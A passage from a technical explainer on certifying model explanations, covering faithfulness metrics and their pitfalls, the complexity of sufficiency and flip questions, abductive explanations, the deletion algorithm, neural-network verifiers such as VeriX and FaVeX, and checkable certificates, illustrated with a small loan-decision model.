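| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
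| 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The second explanation does best on sufficiency and the third does best on comprehensiveness. The first does worst on both but gets a perfect score on infidelity, a metric that here compares each feature's attribution score with the drop in output when only that feature is removed.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because an explanation can be read in more than one way. A list of features could mean that they are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them, and each metric tests one reading. This seems right, and it explains why a certificate avoids the disagreement. All six numbers in the table are correct, so a prover could certify any of them, as long as it stated which one it was claiming. The applicant would still have to work out whether that was the claim she needed.

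*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that several popular metrics correlate weakly with each other, and that a method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that even an exactly correct attribution can get different scores on different models. For example, suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four features, all with the value 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and in each case the weights are the correct attribution. Removing the features one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, which is a better score only because that model relies on fewer features.

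On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and mediocre for the second. They rescaled each score by the best and worst achievable for that model and input. Rescaling changed which models looked most faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within each model. They also found eleven published studies that compared unscaled scores across models.

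Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested metrics on decision trees, which are simple enough to give explanations known to be perfect. Across two datasets of 52,000 images each, the best metric was 30% away from the value it should have given. They concluded that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

Metrics can also miss bad explanations. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), one gradient-based method strongly favoured particular words and positions on models that had failed to learn their task. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were about zero for all the methods, so the scores did not reveal this bias.

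ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle far higher. They then smoothed the attribution maps from several methods, which makes the removed areas more block-like but can't add information about the model. One smoothing filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74.

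Researchers can train directly for a faithfulness score. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce attributions that maximise the area under the insertion curve, which is reasonable if that area is the goal. Hsia and colleagues inflated ERASER scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs.

In the neighbouring field of automated interpretability, language models describe patterns of activity inside other models. An explanation is a short description of the text that activates a pattern. To test it, researchers give a language-model judge the description and a snippet of text with some words marked, and have it classify whether the marked words fit the description.

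*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test, covering 500 patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Nearly all the snippets that activated a pattern had been cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" items) of 0.979. The language-model judges, which were given the explanation, scored 0.838.

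The stored runs didn't record which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the "no" items were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. Chen found no sign that the judges were using the shortcut, although only 16 items per judge could have revealed it. A separate test didn't show that the shortcut changes which patterns score highest. But a high score on these items is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best rule that ignores the explanation.

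In the lender's model, the rule "always name the missed payment" ignores everything else about the applicant, yet against the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) its certificate passes all three runs for every rejected applicant. Each certificate makes a true claim about its applicant, but a perfect record would be nearly worthless as a score for an attribution method, because such a simple rule can match it.

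## Which claims about a prediction have short proofs?

The three-run check tests a subset against a single baseline. A lender might make the stronger claim that certain features guarantee the rejection whatever values the other features have. When there are too many combinations of those values to try, the verifier needs a proof much shorter than the full list of combinations. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, helps separate the claims that always have such proofs from those that probably don't.

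### Complexity classes, in terms of witnesses

In this theory, a computation is quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and the input. Running a model once is quick, but trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no features is not, because each extra feature doubles the number of runs.

Five classes of problem matter here:

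- **P.** The verifier can answer the question quickly without a witness. "Does the model reject (1, 0, 0, 0)?" takes one run.
- **NP.** When the answer is yes, a short witness exists that the verifier can check quickly. For "can changing at most two features flip the decision?", the witness is the changed input.
- **coNP.** When the answer is no, a short witness exists. For "do A and B guarantee the rejection?", one accepted applicant with the same A and B settles it.
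- **Σ₂ᵖ.** When the answer is yes, a short witness exists, but checking it may mean answering a coNP question. For "do some two features guarantee the rejection?", the witness is {A, B}, and the verifier still has to establish that those two do.
- **#P.** The question is how many witnesses there are, such as how many kinds of applicant with a missed payment the model rejects.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in the class. It is *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a check.) Most researchers believe that P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different, but nobody has proved it.

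### Results for three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies four questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. A *free binary decision diagram* is a flow chart that tests one feature at a time and never repeats a feature on any route. Decision trees are the simplest kind. A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A *ReLU network* has layers of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero.

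In their results, a *completion* is an input that keeps the fixed features and gives the others any values:

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
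| How many completions get the output 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The lender's model is simple enough to write in all three forms, which helps to show where the differences come from.

As a decision tree, the model first tests A and approves anyone without a missed payment. It then tests B and rejects anyone without a guarantor. Finally, it tests D, approving homeowners and rejecting the rest. To check whether {A, B} guarantees the rejection, the verifier follows every route that agrees with the applicant on A and B. The only such route ends in rejection. It is also easy to count rejections with only A fixed, which leaves eight completions. The route through B = 1 covers four of them, because C and D can take either value, and the route through B = 0 and D = 0 covers two, so the model rejects 6 of 8. Finding a smallest guaranteeing subset is harder. Each candidate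 is quick to check, but the number of candidates doubles with each feature.

As a perceptron, the model rejects when 2A + B − D ≥ 2. The verifier can check a subset by setting each free feature to the value that most favours approval. With {A, B} fixed, the verifier sets D to 1, and the total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, still a rejection. With only {A} fixed, it sets B to 0 and D to 1, and the total is 1, an approval. A smallest subset is also quick to find. With nothing fixed, the lowest possible total is −1. Fixing A at its actual value raises that total by 2, fixing B raises it by 1, and fixing C or D does nothing, so reaching 2 takes both A and B. Counting completions is harder because the verifier must count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and there are no separate routes to add up.

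The model can be written as the ReLU network max(0, A − max(0, D − B)), which equals 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. Larger ReLU networks can represent any logical formula, because for values of 0 and 1, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) means "*a* and *b*", and 1 − *a* means "not *a*". Questions about networks therefore include *satisfiability*, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true.

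Barceló and colleagues proposed a formal way to compare interpretability, in which one kind of model is more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. Decision diagrams and perceptrons mostly beat networks on this measure, but neither clearly beats the other. They don't insist that this is the right notion of interpretability. Even if it isn't, the results are useful to someone checking a certificate, because they show for which kinds of model the verifier needs little help from the prover.

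Claims about a prediction are hard to check for many practical models. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) cite similar hardness results for tree ensembles such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A lender that replaces one tree with several hundred may get better predictions but lose the ability to check these claims quickly.

### Proving a flip and proving a guarantee

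The two basic claims differ in one logical symbol. Let *z* range over all possible inputs. Changing the features in *S* can flip the prediction if

∃*z*: *f*(*z_S*, *x_−S*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where ∃ means "there is at least one". The subset *S* is robustly sufficient if

∀*z*: *f*(*x_S*, *z_−S*) = *f*(*x*),

where ∀ means "for every".

One changed input, called a contrastive witness, is enough to prove the first claim. It can refute the second claim but not prove it. For example, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) proves that a guarantor would have got the rejected applicant the loan. It also keeps her missed payment, so it refutes the claim that {A} always suffices, even though {A} passes under the zero baseline. Because the input changes only B, it refutes the same claim for every subset that leaves out B.

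Deciding whether *k* changes can flip a network's prediction is NP-complete, but the hard part is finding the changes, which the prover does.

The opposite answer is harder to prove. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she could not have got the loan by changing any two fields of her form. This is a coNP claim. She could refute it with one example, but the lender has no single example that would prove it.

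Some true guarantees of robust sufficiency probably have no short proof. For any logical formula, one can build a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the network outputs 0 on some input, the empty subset of features is robustly sufficient for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true. So if every true guarantee of robust sufficiency had a short proof, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP. Most researchers expect that NP and coNP are not equal.

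The theory makes it unlikely that every true guarantee has a short proof, but guarantees about particular models can still have one. For example, a verifier can prove that {A, B} suffices by running the lender's model four times. Neural-network verifiers, which are programs that search for proofs about a network's outputs, succeed on some much larger models.

When a guarantee has no proof, a lender could publish the claim and invite others to refute it. If the claim is false, anyone with access to the model could refute it by finding one counterexample. But if nobody finds one, the claim may be true or the search may be hard, and the applicant can't tell which.

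When features such as income are continuous, the only counterexamples might have values with impractically many digits. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the results to this setting by using a different witness. The prover lists which ReLU units are active and which output zero, instead of providing an input. With that pattern fixed, the network is a linear function, so the verifier can quickly check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

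### Certificates of minimality

Since the whole application is always sufficient, a lender may also want to show that its subset contains no unnecessary features. Bassan, Huang and Katz distinguish two versions of this claim. A sufficient subset is *subset-minimal* if no smaller subset inside it is sufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient subset has fewer features.

For robust sufficiency, subset-minimality is easy to certify. A robustly sufficient subset stays sufficient when it grows, because fixing another feature only removes some of the completions. So if dropping any single feature on its own breaks the guarantee, dropping several can't restore it, and the prover needs only one counterexample per feature. For {A, B}, the input (0, 1, 1, 1) shows that B alone isn't enough, and (1, 0, 1, 1) shows that A alone isn't enough. The verifier runs the model twice to check these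 counterexamples, but it still needs a separate proof that {A, B} is sufficient.

Baseline sufficiency doesn't behave this way, as {A} and {A, D} showed in the three-run check, so dropping one feature at a time can miss a smaller sufficient subset. Suppose a different model rejects an applicant when A is 1 and B equals D. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and the zero baseline, {A, B, D} preserves the rejection, and dropping any one feature loses it. But {A} also preserves it, because resetting both B and D makes them equal again. To certify subset-minimality here, the prover would have to rule out every smaller subset, and their number doubles with each added feature.

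Cardinal minimality is harder to prove under any rule. To show that a robustly sufficient subset of 10 features out of 30 is the smallest, the prover has to refute all 14,307,150 subsets of 9 features, but one counterexample can refute many subsets at once. In the lending model, (0, 1, 1, 1) refutes every subset without A, and (1, 0, 1, 1) refutes every subset without B, so any robustly sufficient subset must contain both. The two inputs that certified {A, B} as subset-minimal therefore also certify it as the smallest.

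The same argument works whenever the prover can find *k* contrastive witnesses that change *k* non-overlapping groups of features. Any robustly sufficient subset needs at least one feature from each group, so it has at least *k* features. This bound can be lower than the true minimum. Suppose a model rejects anyone with at least two of three warning signs, and an applicant has all three. Two signs are needed to guarantee her rejection. Flipping the decision also requires changing two signs, and any two pairs of signs overlap, so the argument proves only that at least one feature is needed. The prover could instead list all three pairs. No single feature belongs to every pair, so at least two features are needed. For a large model, a list like that could become impractically long.

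How hard the search for a smallest subset is depends on the replacement rule. For ReLU networks, the results of Barceló and colleagues and of Bassan and colleagues in their 2025 paper fit together like this:

| Replacement rule | Checking one subset | Finding a smallest subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | one run | NP-complete |
| Every possible value | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Random values | can require exact counting | NP^PP-hard |

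The last entry refers to NP problems in which the person checking the witness may also need answers to questions of the form "do most completions give this output?"

Approximating the smallest sufficient subset is also hard in the worst case. Let *n* be the number of features and ε any positive number. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a baseline-sufficient or probabilistically sufficient subset within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard. The entire input is already within a factor of *n*, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better approximation unless P = NP. For robust sufficiency, getting within a factor of *n*^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

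These are limits on what a search can guarantee. Bassan and colleagues point out that they don't directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. A lender may well find a short subset but may be unable to give the applicant evidence that no shorter one exists.

### Sampling instead of counting

To guarantee a prediction for every possible value, the lender may have to name a long list of features just to exclude a few unlikely cases. The lender could instead claim that the missed payment leads to rejection in most cases. If fair coin flips set B, C and D, the probability of rejection is exactly 75%, from the 6 in 8 cases counted above.

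Exact counts are #P-complete even for perceptrons, but a verifier who can accept a small error doesn't need one. It can draw *m* random completions, run the model on each, and record the proportion rejected. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2*m*ε²). To keep that chance below α, it is enough to take

*m* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, *m* is ln(200)/0.005, which gives the earlier figure of about 1,060 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of features, so the verifier needs the same 1,060 runs whether there are eight completions or a billion. Greater precision does require more runs, about 26,500 for an error of 0.01.

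This works only if the prover can't choose the completions. A lender that picked its own 1,060 could include only applicants without a guarantor, and the model would reject them all. Letting the lender choose the seed of a random number generator is safer but not enough. Only about one seed in ten thousand would push the estimate from 75% to 80%, but a lender with a fast model can try that many in a few minutes. The verifier should draw the completions itself, after the lender has fixed its claim.

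Sampling also can't replace a proof that a subset always suffices. Suppose the model rejects all 1,060 randomly sampled completions. The verifier can then be 99% confident that the model accepts fewer than about 0.43% of all possible completions. With 30 free yes-or-no features, the model could still accept more than four million completions, and any one of them would refute the guarantee.

The certificate must also state the distribution, since real applicants' features aren't uniform and independent. The distribution can be a fixed dataset of past applicants, which lets the verifier compute the proportion exactly by running the model once for each person who matches the applicant on the fixed features. If only three people match, though, the proportion isn't very informative for the applicant.

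Probabilistic claims have the same problem with minimality as baseline claims, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Bassan and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that this changes if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining one prediction. The lender's model illustrates both cases, again with fair coins:

| Features fixed | Chance that this applicant's rejection survives | Average chance that a decision survives, over all applicants |
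| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| {A} | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| {A, D} | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| {A, B} | 1.00 | 0.88 |

For the rejected applicant, fixing D as well as A lowers the chance of rejection from 0.75 to 0.50, because owning a home counts in her favour. The average still rises, because knowing more about people generally makes the decisions about them easier to predict.

Adding features to the subset never lowers the average, so a search that drops features one at a time always ends with a subset-minimal explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove that this search takes polynomial time for any model, including neural networks, when the distribution comes from a fixed dataset. For a single prediction, however, finding a subset-minimal explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The applicant needs an explanation of a single prediction, and for hers {A, D} is a worse explanation than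 {A}, although it is better on average.

### P versus NP after October 2026

Barceló's and Bassan's classifications are theorems that hold whether or not P equals NP, but the conclusion that the hard problems have no quick solution depends on that open question. If P equaled NP, then NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would all equal P, and a verifier could check robust sufficiency quickly without a witness, though exact counting might still be hard.

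Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a separate reason to expect the worst cases to take exponential time. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999 for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some positive constant. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

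The hypothesis is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, OpenAI released a refutation in October 2026, along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then released its own. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, and it can count a formula's solutions as well as decide whether there are any.

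The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. For a million variables, log log *n* / √log *n* is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, ignoring the constant hidden in the O. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this kind bring no gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

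The algorithm also does not provide short proofs of guarantees. Running it to the end proves that a formula has no solution, but a verifier would have to repeat nearly all of that work.

A somewhat weaker hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, may replace the old one. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and researchers can still use it to derive lower bounds for other problems. If it is true, no algorithm comes close to answering the hard questions about networks quickly in the worst case.

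The refutation doesn't automatically speed up other NP problems either, since translating them into 3-SAT often adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. The natural translation turns *n* variables into roughly *n* log *n*, which cancels the gain. Translating a ReLU network seems likely to be worse, because the formula needs variables for the internal units as well as the features. For a network with 30 features and a million units, trying all billion or so inputs would be far faster than solving the formula.

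In practice, people solve satisfiability problems with conflict-driven clause learning, which often runs much faster than its worst case. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat it.

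## How can one prove that a subset always suffices?

Four runs prove that {A, B} guarantees the rejection in the lender's model, but a larger model has far too many inputs to try, so a proof requires reasoning about the model itself. The field of formal, or logic-based, explainability builds tools for this, partly because explanations without a proof can be wrong. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined bank loan and an approved one.

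The field's central concept is the *abductive explanation*, a robustly sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. For the rejected applicant, {A, B} is the only abductive explanation.

Abductive explanations can disagree sharply with attribution scores. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) gives a small regression tree with three features that outputs 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1. For such an input, the only abductive explanation is the first feature. But if uniformly random values replace missing features, its Shapley score is exactly 0, while the other two features score −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley scores can mislead people. One could reply that the scores explain why the output differs from its average of 13/16. Even so, it would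 be wrong to take the score of 0 to mean that the first feature didn't matter in this tree.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an abductive explanation needs a *solver*, a program that either finds an input with a different prediction or proves that there is none. (The literature on neural networks calls these programs verifiers, but they aren't the party that checks a certificate.) The algorithm has four steps:

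1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, along with any features already free.
3. Use the solver to find out whether the prediction can now change. If it can, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave it free.
4. Repeat for the remaining features. The ones still fixed at the end are the explanation.

For the rejected applicant, the algorithm runs like this:

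| Feature tested | Free during the test | Can the prediction change? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | yes, with (0, 1, 1, 1) | fix A again |
| B | B | yes, with (1, 0, 1, 1) | fix B again |
| C | C | no | leave C free |
| D | C and D | no | leave D free |

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because if freeing a feature can change the prediction now, it still can after more features become free. With *n* features, it therefore runs *n* tests, although there are 2^*n* subsets.

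The order in which the algorithm tests features can affect which subset it returns. If the model rejects anyone with at least two of three warning signs and an applicant has all three, the algorithm frees whichever sign it tests first and returns the other two.

The search also produces most of what a third party needs. Each "yes" comes with a changed input, which serves as a counterexample for certifying subset-minimality. A "no" comes with no evidence, but only the last one needs to be checked, because if freeing C and D together can't change the prediction, freeing C alone can't either. However long the search took, the third party only has to run the model once for each feature in the subset and check the guarantee behind the last "no".

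The difficulty of each question depends on the model. Marques-Silva lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among the models for which the whole search takes polynomial time. Random forests and other tree ensembles need general-purpose solvers, which can be slow in the worst case but often aren't. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains 3,755 predictions of tree ensembles with 50 trees per class. The datasets had 7 to 60 features. On average, finding one abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds, and the explanation contained nine features.

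### Monotonic models

In a monotonic model, raising a feature never lowers the prediction. The lender's model is monotonic if one reverses the scale for D, because a missed payment can only push towards rejection, while having a guarantor or owning a home can only push towards approval.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, show that each of the algorithm's checks then takes two runs of the classifier. One run sets all the free features to their lowest values, and the other to their highest. Every other choice of values lies between these two, and so does its prediction. If the two predictions are the same, every other choice must give that prediction too.

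Their example is a model that grades students. It computes the score

max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project),

where each mark is between 0 and 10, and gives an A for a score of at least 9. A student with the marks (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A.

| Mark tested | Lowest input | Highest input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0): C | (10, 10, 5, 0): A | fix |
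| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0): E | (10, 10, 5, 0): A | fix |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0): A | (10, 10, 10, 0): A | leave free |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0): A | (10, 10, 10, 10): A | leave free |

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A. The search took eight runs and required only that the model be monotonic.

Checking the subset takes even less work. The two runs in the last row prove that the quiz and the exam suffice, even though the other two marks can take infinitely many values. The low inputs in the first two rows show that neither mark is enough without the other. The certificate needs no witness beyond the subset, because the verifier can work out all four inputs.

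But the check is sound only if the model is monotonic. The earlier model, which rejects an applicant when A is 1 and B equals D, is not. Its owner could still say that it is monotonic and claim that {A} guarantees the rejection of (1, 1, 1, 1). The two-run check would pass, because the model rejects both the lowest input with A = 1, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the highest, (1, 1, 1, 1). Yet the model approves (1, 1, 1, 0), so {A} does not guarantee rejection. The verifier therefore needs an independent reason to believe that the model is monotonic, such as a design that forces it to be.

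### Bounding a network's output

Neural networks usually aren't monotonic, so a solver has to bound the output over a whole region of inputs. The lender's network from the previous section, max(0, A − max(0, D − B)), is an easy case. If A and B are fixed at 1 and D can be anything from 0 to 1, then D − B is at most 0, the inner maximum is 0, and the output is exactly 1. This single pass through the network covers every value of C and D, including fractional ones that no applicant could have.

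Bounds like these are often too loose. Suppose a network rejects when

0.5 + max(0, *t*) − *t*

is positive, and *t* can be anything from −1 to 1. If the solver bounds each term separately, max(0, *t*) is at least 0 and −*t* is at least −1, so the score is at least −0.5, which proves nothing. But the solver can split the problem in two. When *t* is at least 0, the first maximum equals *t* and the score is exactly 0.5. When *t* is negative, the score is 0.5 − *t*, which is above 0.5. The score is therefore always positive, and the network always rejects.

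This method is called *branch and bound*. The solver picks a ReLU unit that could be either active or zero, treats the two cases separately, and keeps splitting wherever its bound is too loose. Modern solvers replace each undecided unit with a triangle that contains its graph. This accounts for how the terms vary together and would settle this example without a split. Meanwhile, they search for counterexamples by following gradients. Each split can still double the number of cases, so in practice researchers set a time limit, which makes "don't know" a third possible answer.

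With images, researchers usually also weaken the claim by letting each free pixel move only a distance ε from its actual value, instead of taking any value. Marques-Silva calls the results distance-restricted explanations. They require only existing tools for testing whether small changes to an input can flip a prediction, but they don't cover larger changes to the free pixels. A pixel that can vary by a tenth of its range without changing the prediction might still change it by going from black to white.

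### VeriX and its successors

VeriX (2023) applies the deletion algorithm to neural networks one feature at a time. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free many features at once and halves the batch when that fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces a third method, FaVeX, which begins with batches and switches to single features once halving isolates a feature it can't free. When FaVeX looks for a counterexample, it also starts from the result of the previous search and varies only the newly freed feature.

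The researchers rebuilt the two earlier search strategies around the same solver to compare them fairly. These are their average results over 100 images, for networks with 20 or 100 ReLU units:

| Units, images | VeriX strategy | VeriX+ strategy | FaVeX | Features in explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, handwritten digits | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s | 71 |
| 20, traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s | 352 |
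| 100, handwritten digits | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s | 83 |
| 100, traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s | 287 |
| 100, small photographs | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s | 204 |

All three strategies tested the features in the same order for this comparison. Using VeriX's own order instead raised the average explanation size for traffic signs on the smaller network from 352 features to 737. Explanations from either order come with a guarantee, so a guarantee doesn't mean that an explanation is short enough to be useful.

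On larger networks, the solver often runs out of time. The usual response is to fix the feature and count it as part of the explanation. This preserves the guarantee but can add many features that might be irrelevant. On a network with 230,000 ReLU units and a limit of 60 seconds per question, explaining one handwritten digit took about four hours. The explanation had 452 of the image's 784 pixels, and the solver hadn't found a counterexample for any of them.

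*Faster Verified Explanations* therefore reports the undecided features, or *unknowns*, separately from the *counterfactuals*, for which the solver found a changed input with a different prediction. The remaining features, the *invariants*, can all vary together, within ε, without changing the prediction. The main difference from the usual method is that unknowns can still vary during later tests, so the solver can search more inputs for counterexamples.

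The two methods give different explanations for a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. Under both methods, the solver frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6 and times out on 7. The usual method fixes 7, then frees 8 and times out on 9, so its explanation is {6, 7, 9}. The new method leaves 7 free and finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. Its explanation, {6, 7, 8, 9}, is larger, but only feature 7 is still undecided.

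The gain is bigger on the larger networks:

| Units, images | Method | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24,600, digits | usual | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| 24,600, digits | three groups | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 24,600, photographs | usual | 0 | 461 | 150 min |
| 24,600, photographs | three groups | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000, digits | usual | 0 | 452 | 239 min |
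| 230,000, digits | three groups | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000, photographs | usual | 0 | 731 | 425 min |
| 230,000, photographs | three groups | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

(The averages are over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.)

The changed input for a counterfactual pixel may also change the unknown pixels, so it doesn't show that the explanation needs that pixel. We can conclude only that the counterfactuals and unknowns together are sufficient, and that any smaller sufficient subset of them either consists of exactly the counterfactuals or contains at least one unknown. With 249 unknowns, many such subsets remain possible.

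These networks are also favourable cases, because their developers trained them to be easy to verify. Even so, an explanation takes an hour or more, and the larger network has only 17 million parameters.

### Certifying a region of changed inputs

The contrastive witness (1, 0, 1, 1) shows that the rejected applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, but it covers only that one input. If she finds a guarantor and then applies in person, her input is no longer (1, 0, 1, 1), so the witness doesn't cover it.

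Ignatiev and colleagues instead certify a whole region. Their certificate lists the features to change, their new values, and a *support*, which is the set of features that must keep their current values. All other features can take any value. For the applicant, the feature to change is B (the guarantor) and the support is D (her home). The lender's model approves everyone with both, so the region covers all four combinations of A and C. If she changes A instead, the support is empty, because the model approves anyone who hasn't missed a payment.

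The method runs the deletion algorithm twice. The first pass searches for a subset-minimal set of features whose change can flip the prediction, and keeps the changed input as a witness. The second pass searches for an abductive explanation of the witness's prediction. For the witness (1, 0, 1, 1), freeing A or C never undoes the approval, but freeing D can, since (1, 0, 1, 0) is a rejection. The second pass can skip testing the changed features because Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the witness always has an abductive explanation containing all of them.

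They ran this on the 3,755 predictions mentioned above, using tree ensembles and then small neural networks with 24 hidden ReLU units:

| Mean (median) | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features to change | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features in the support | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Time | 2.1 s (0.5 s) | 0.31 s (0.08 s) |

The regions were much larger for the ensembles, where 58% of features were free on average, compared with 17% for the networks. For 22% of the networks' predictions, no feature was free, so the region contained only the witness. This happened partly because many witnesses lay very close to the boundary between two predictions. Moving each witness further from the boundary took about 4 milliseconds and reduced that share to 12%.

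The extra guarantee didn't usually require changing more features. DiCE, a popular tool that returns a single changed input, changed at least as many features in 87% of cases for the ensembles and 80% for the networks. An alternative is to list every closest input with a different prediction. For the ensembles, that search reached a five-minute limit on 428 predictions, and one completed list had 17,697 entries.

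### Who can check the answer?

Running the model is enough to confirm that an input keeps the subset's values but changes the prediction, as Ignatiev and colleagues did for their networks' witnesses. But when a solver reports that no such input exists, an outsider has to trust a complicated program, as LEDA's users did before its maintainers added witnesses.

The outsider could run the solver again. This takes less time than finding the explanation did, because only the last "no" needs checking. The explanation of a handwritten digit took four hours to find, but it depends on one successful query, which the solver completed within its 60-second limit. A fresh run might take longer if the solver had reused work from earlier queries. This check may well be enough for a regulator with a graphics card and a copy of the model.

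Rerunning the solver isn't independent evidence, since a bug would produce the same wrong answer twice. Some of these solvers are also hard to inspect. Ignatiev and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial product, for their networks, and FaVeX uses it for some of the questions about small networks. The solvers' numerical settings matter too. Ignatiev and colleagues counted a prediction as changed only if another class won by at least 0.0001, so a certified region could contain an input where another class wins by less.

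A solver's result that no solution exists is a certificate only if it comes with a proof that a small, simple program can replay. Solvers for logical formulas can log the steps by which they rule out every solution, and a separate program then checks the log. Marques-Silva calls this kind of certification a hallmark of automated reasoning.

Networks allow a similar proof. The perceptron version of the lender's model, for example, rejects when 2A + B − D ≥ 2. To prove that {A, B} suffices, the prover uses three facts: A ≥ 1, B ≥ 1 and −D ≥ −1. Multiplying these inequalities by 2, 1 and 1 and adding them gives 2A + B − D ≥ 2. The multipliers are the witness, and although finding them can take an optimisation program, checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions.

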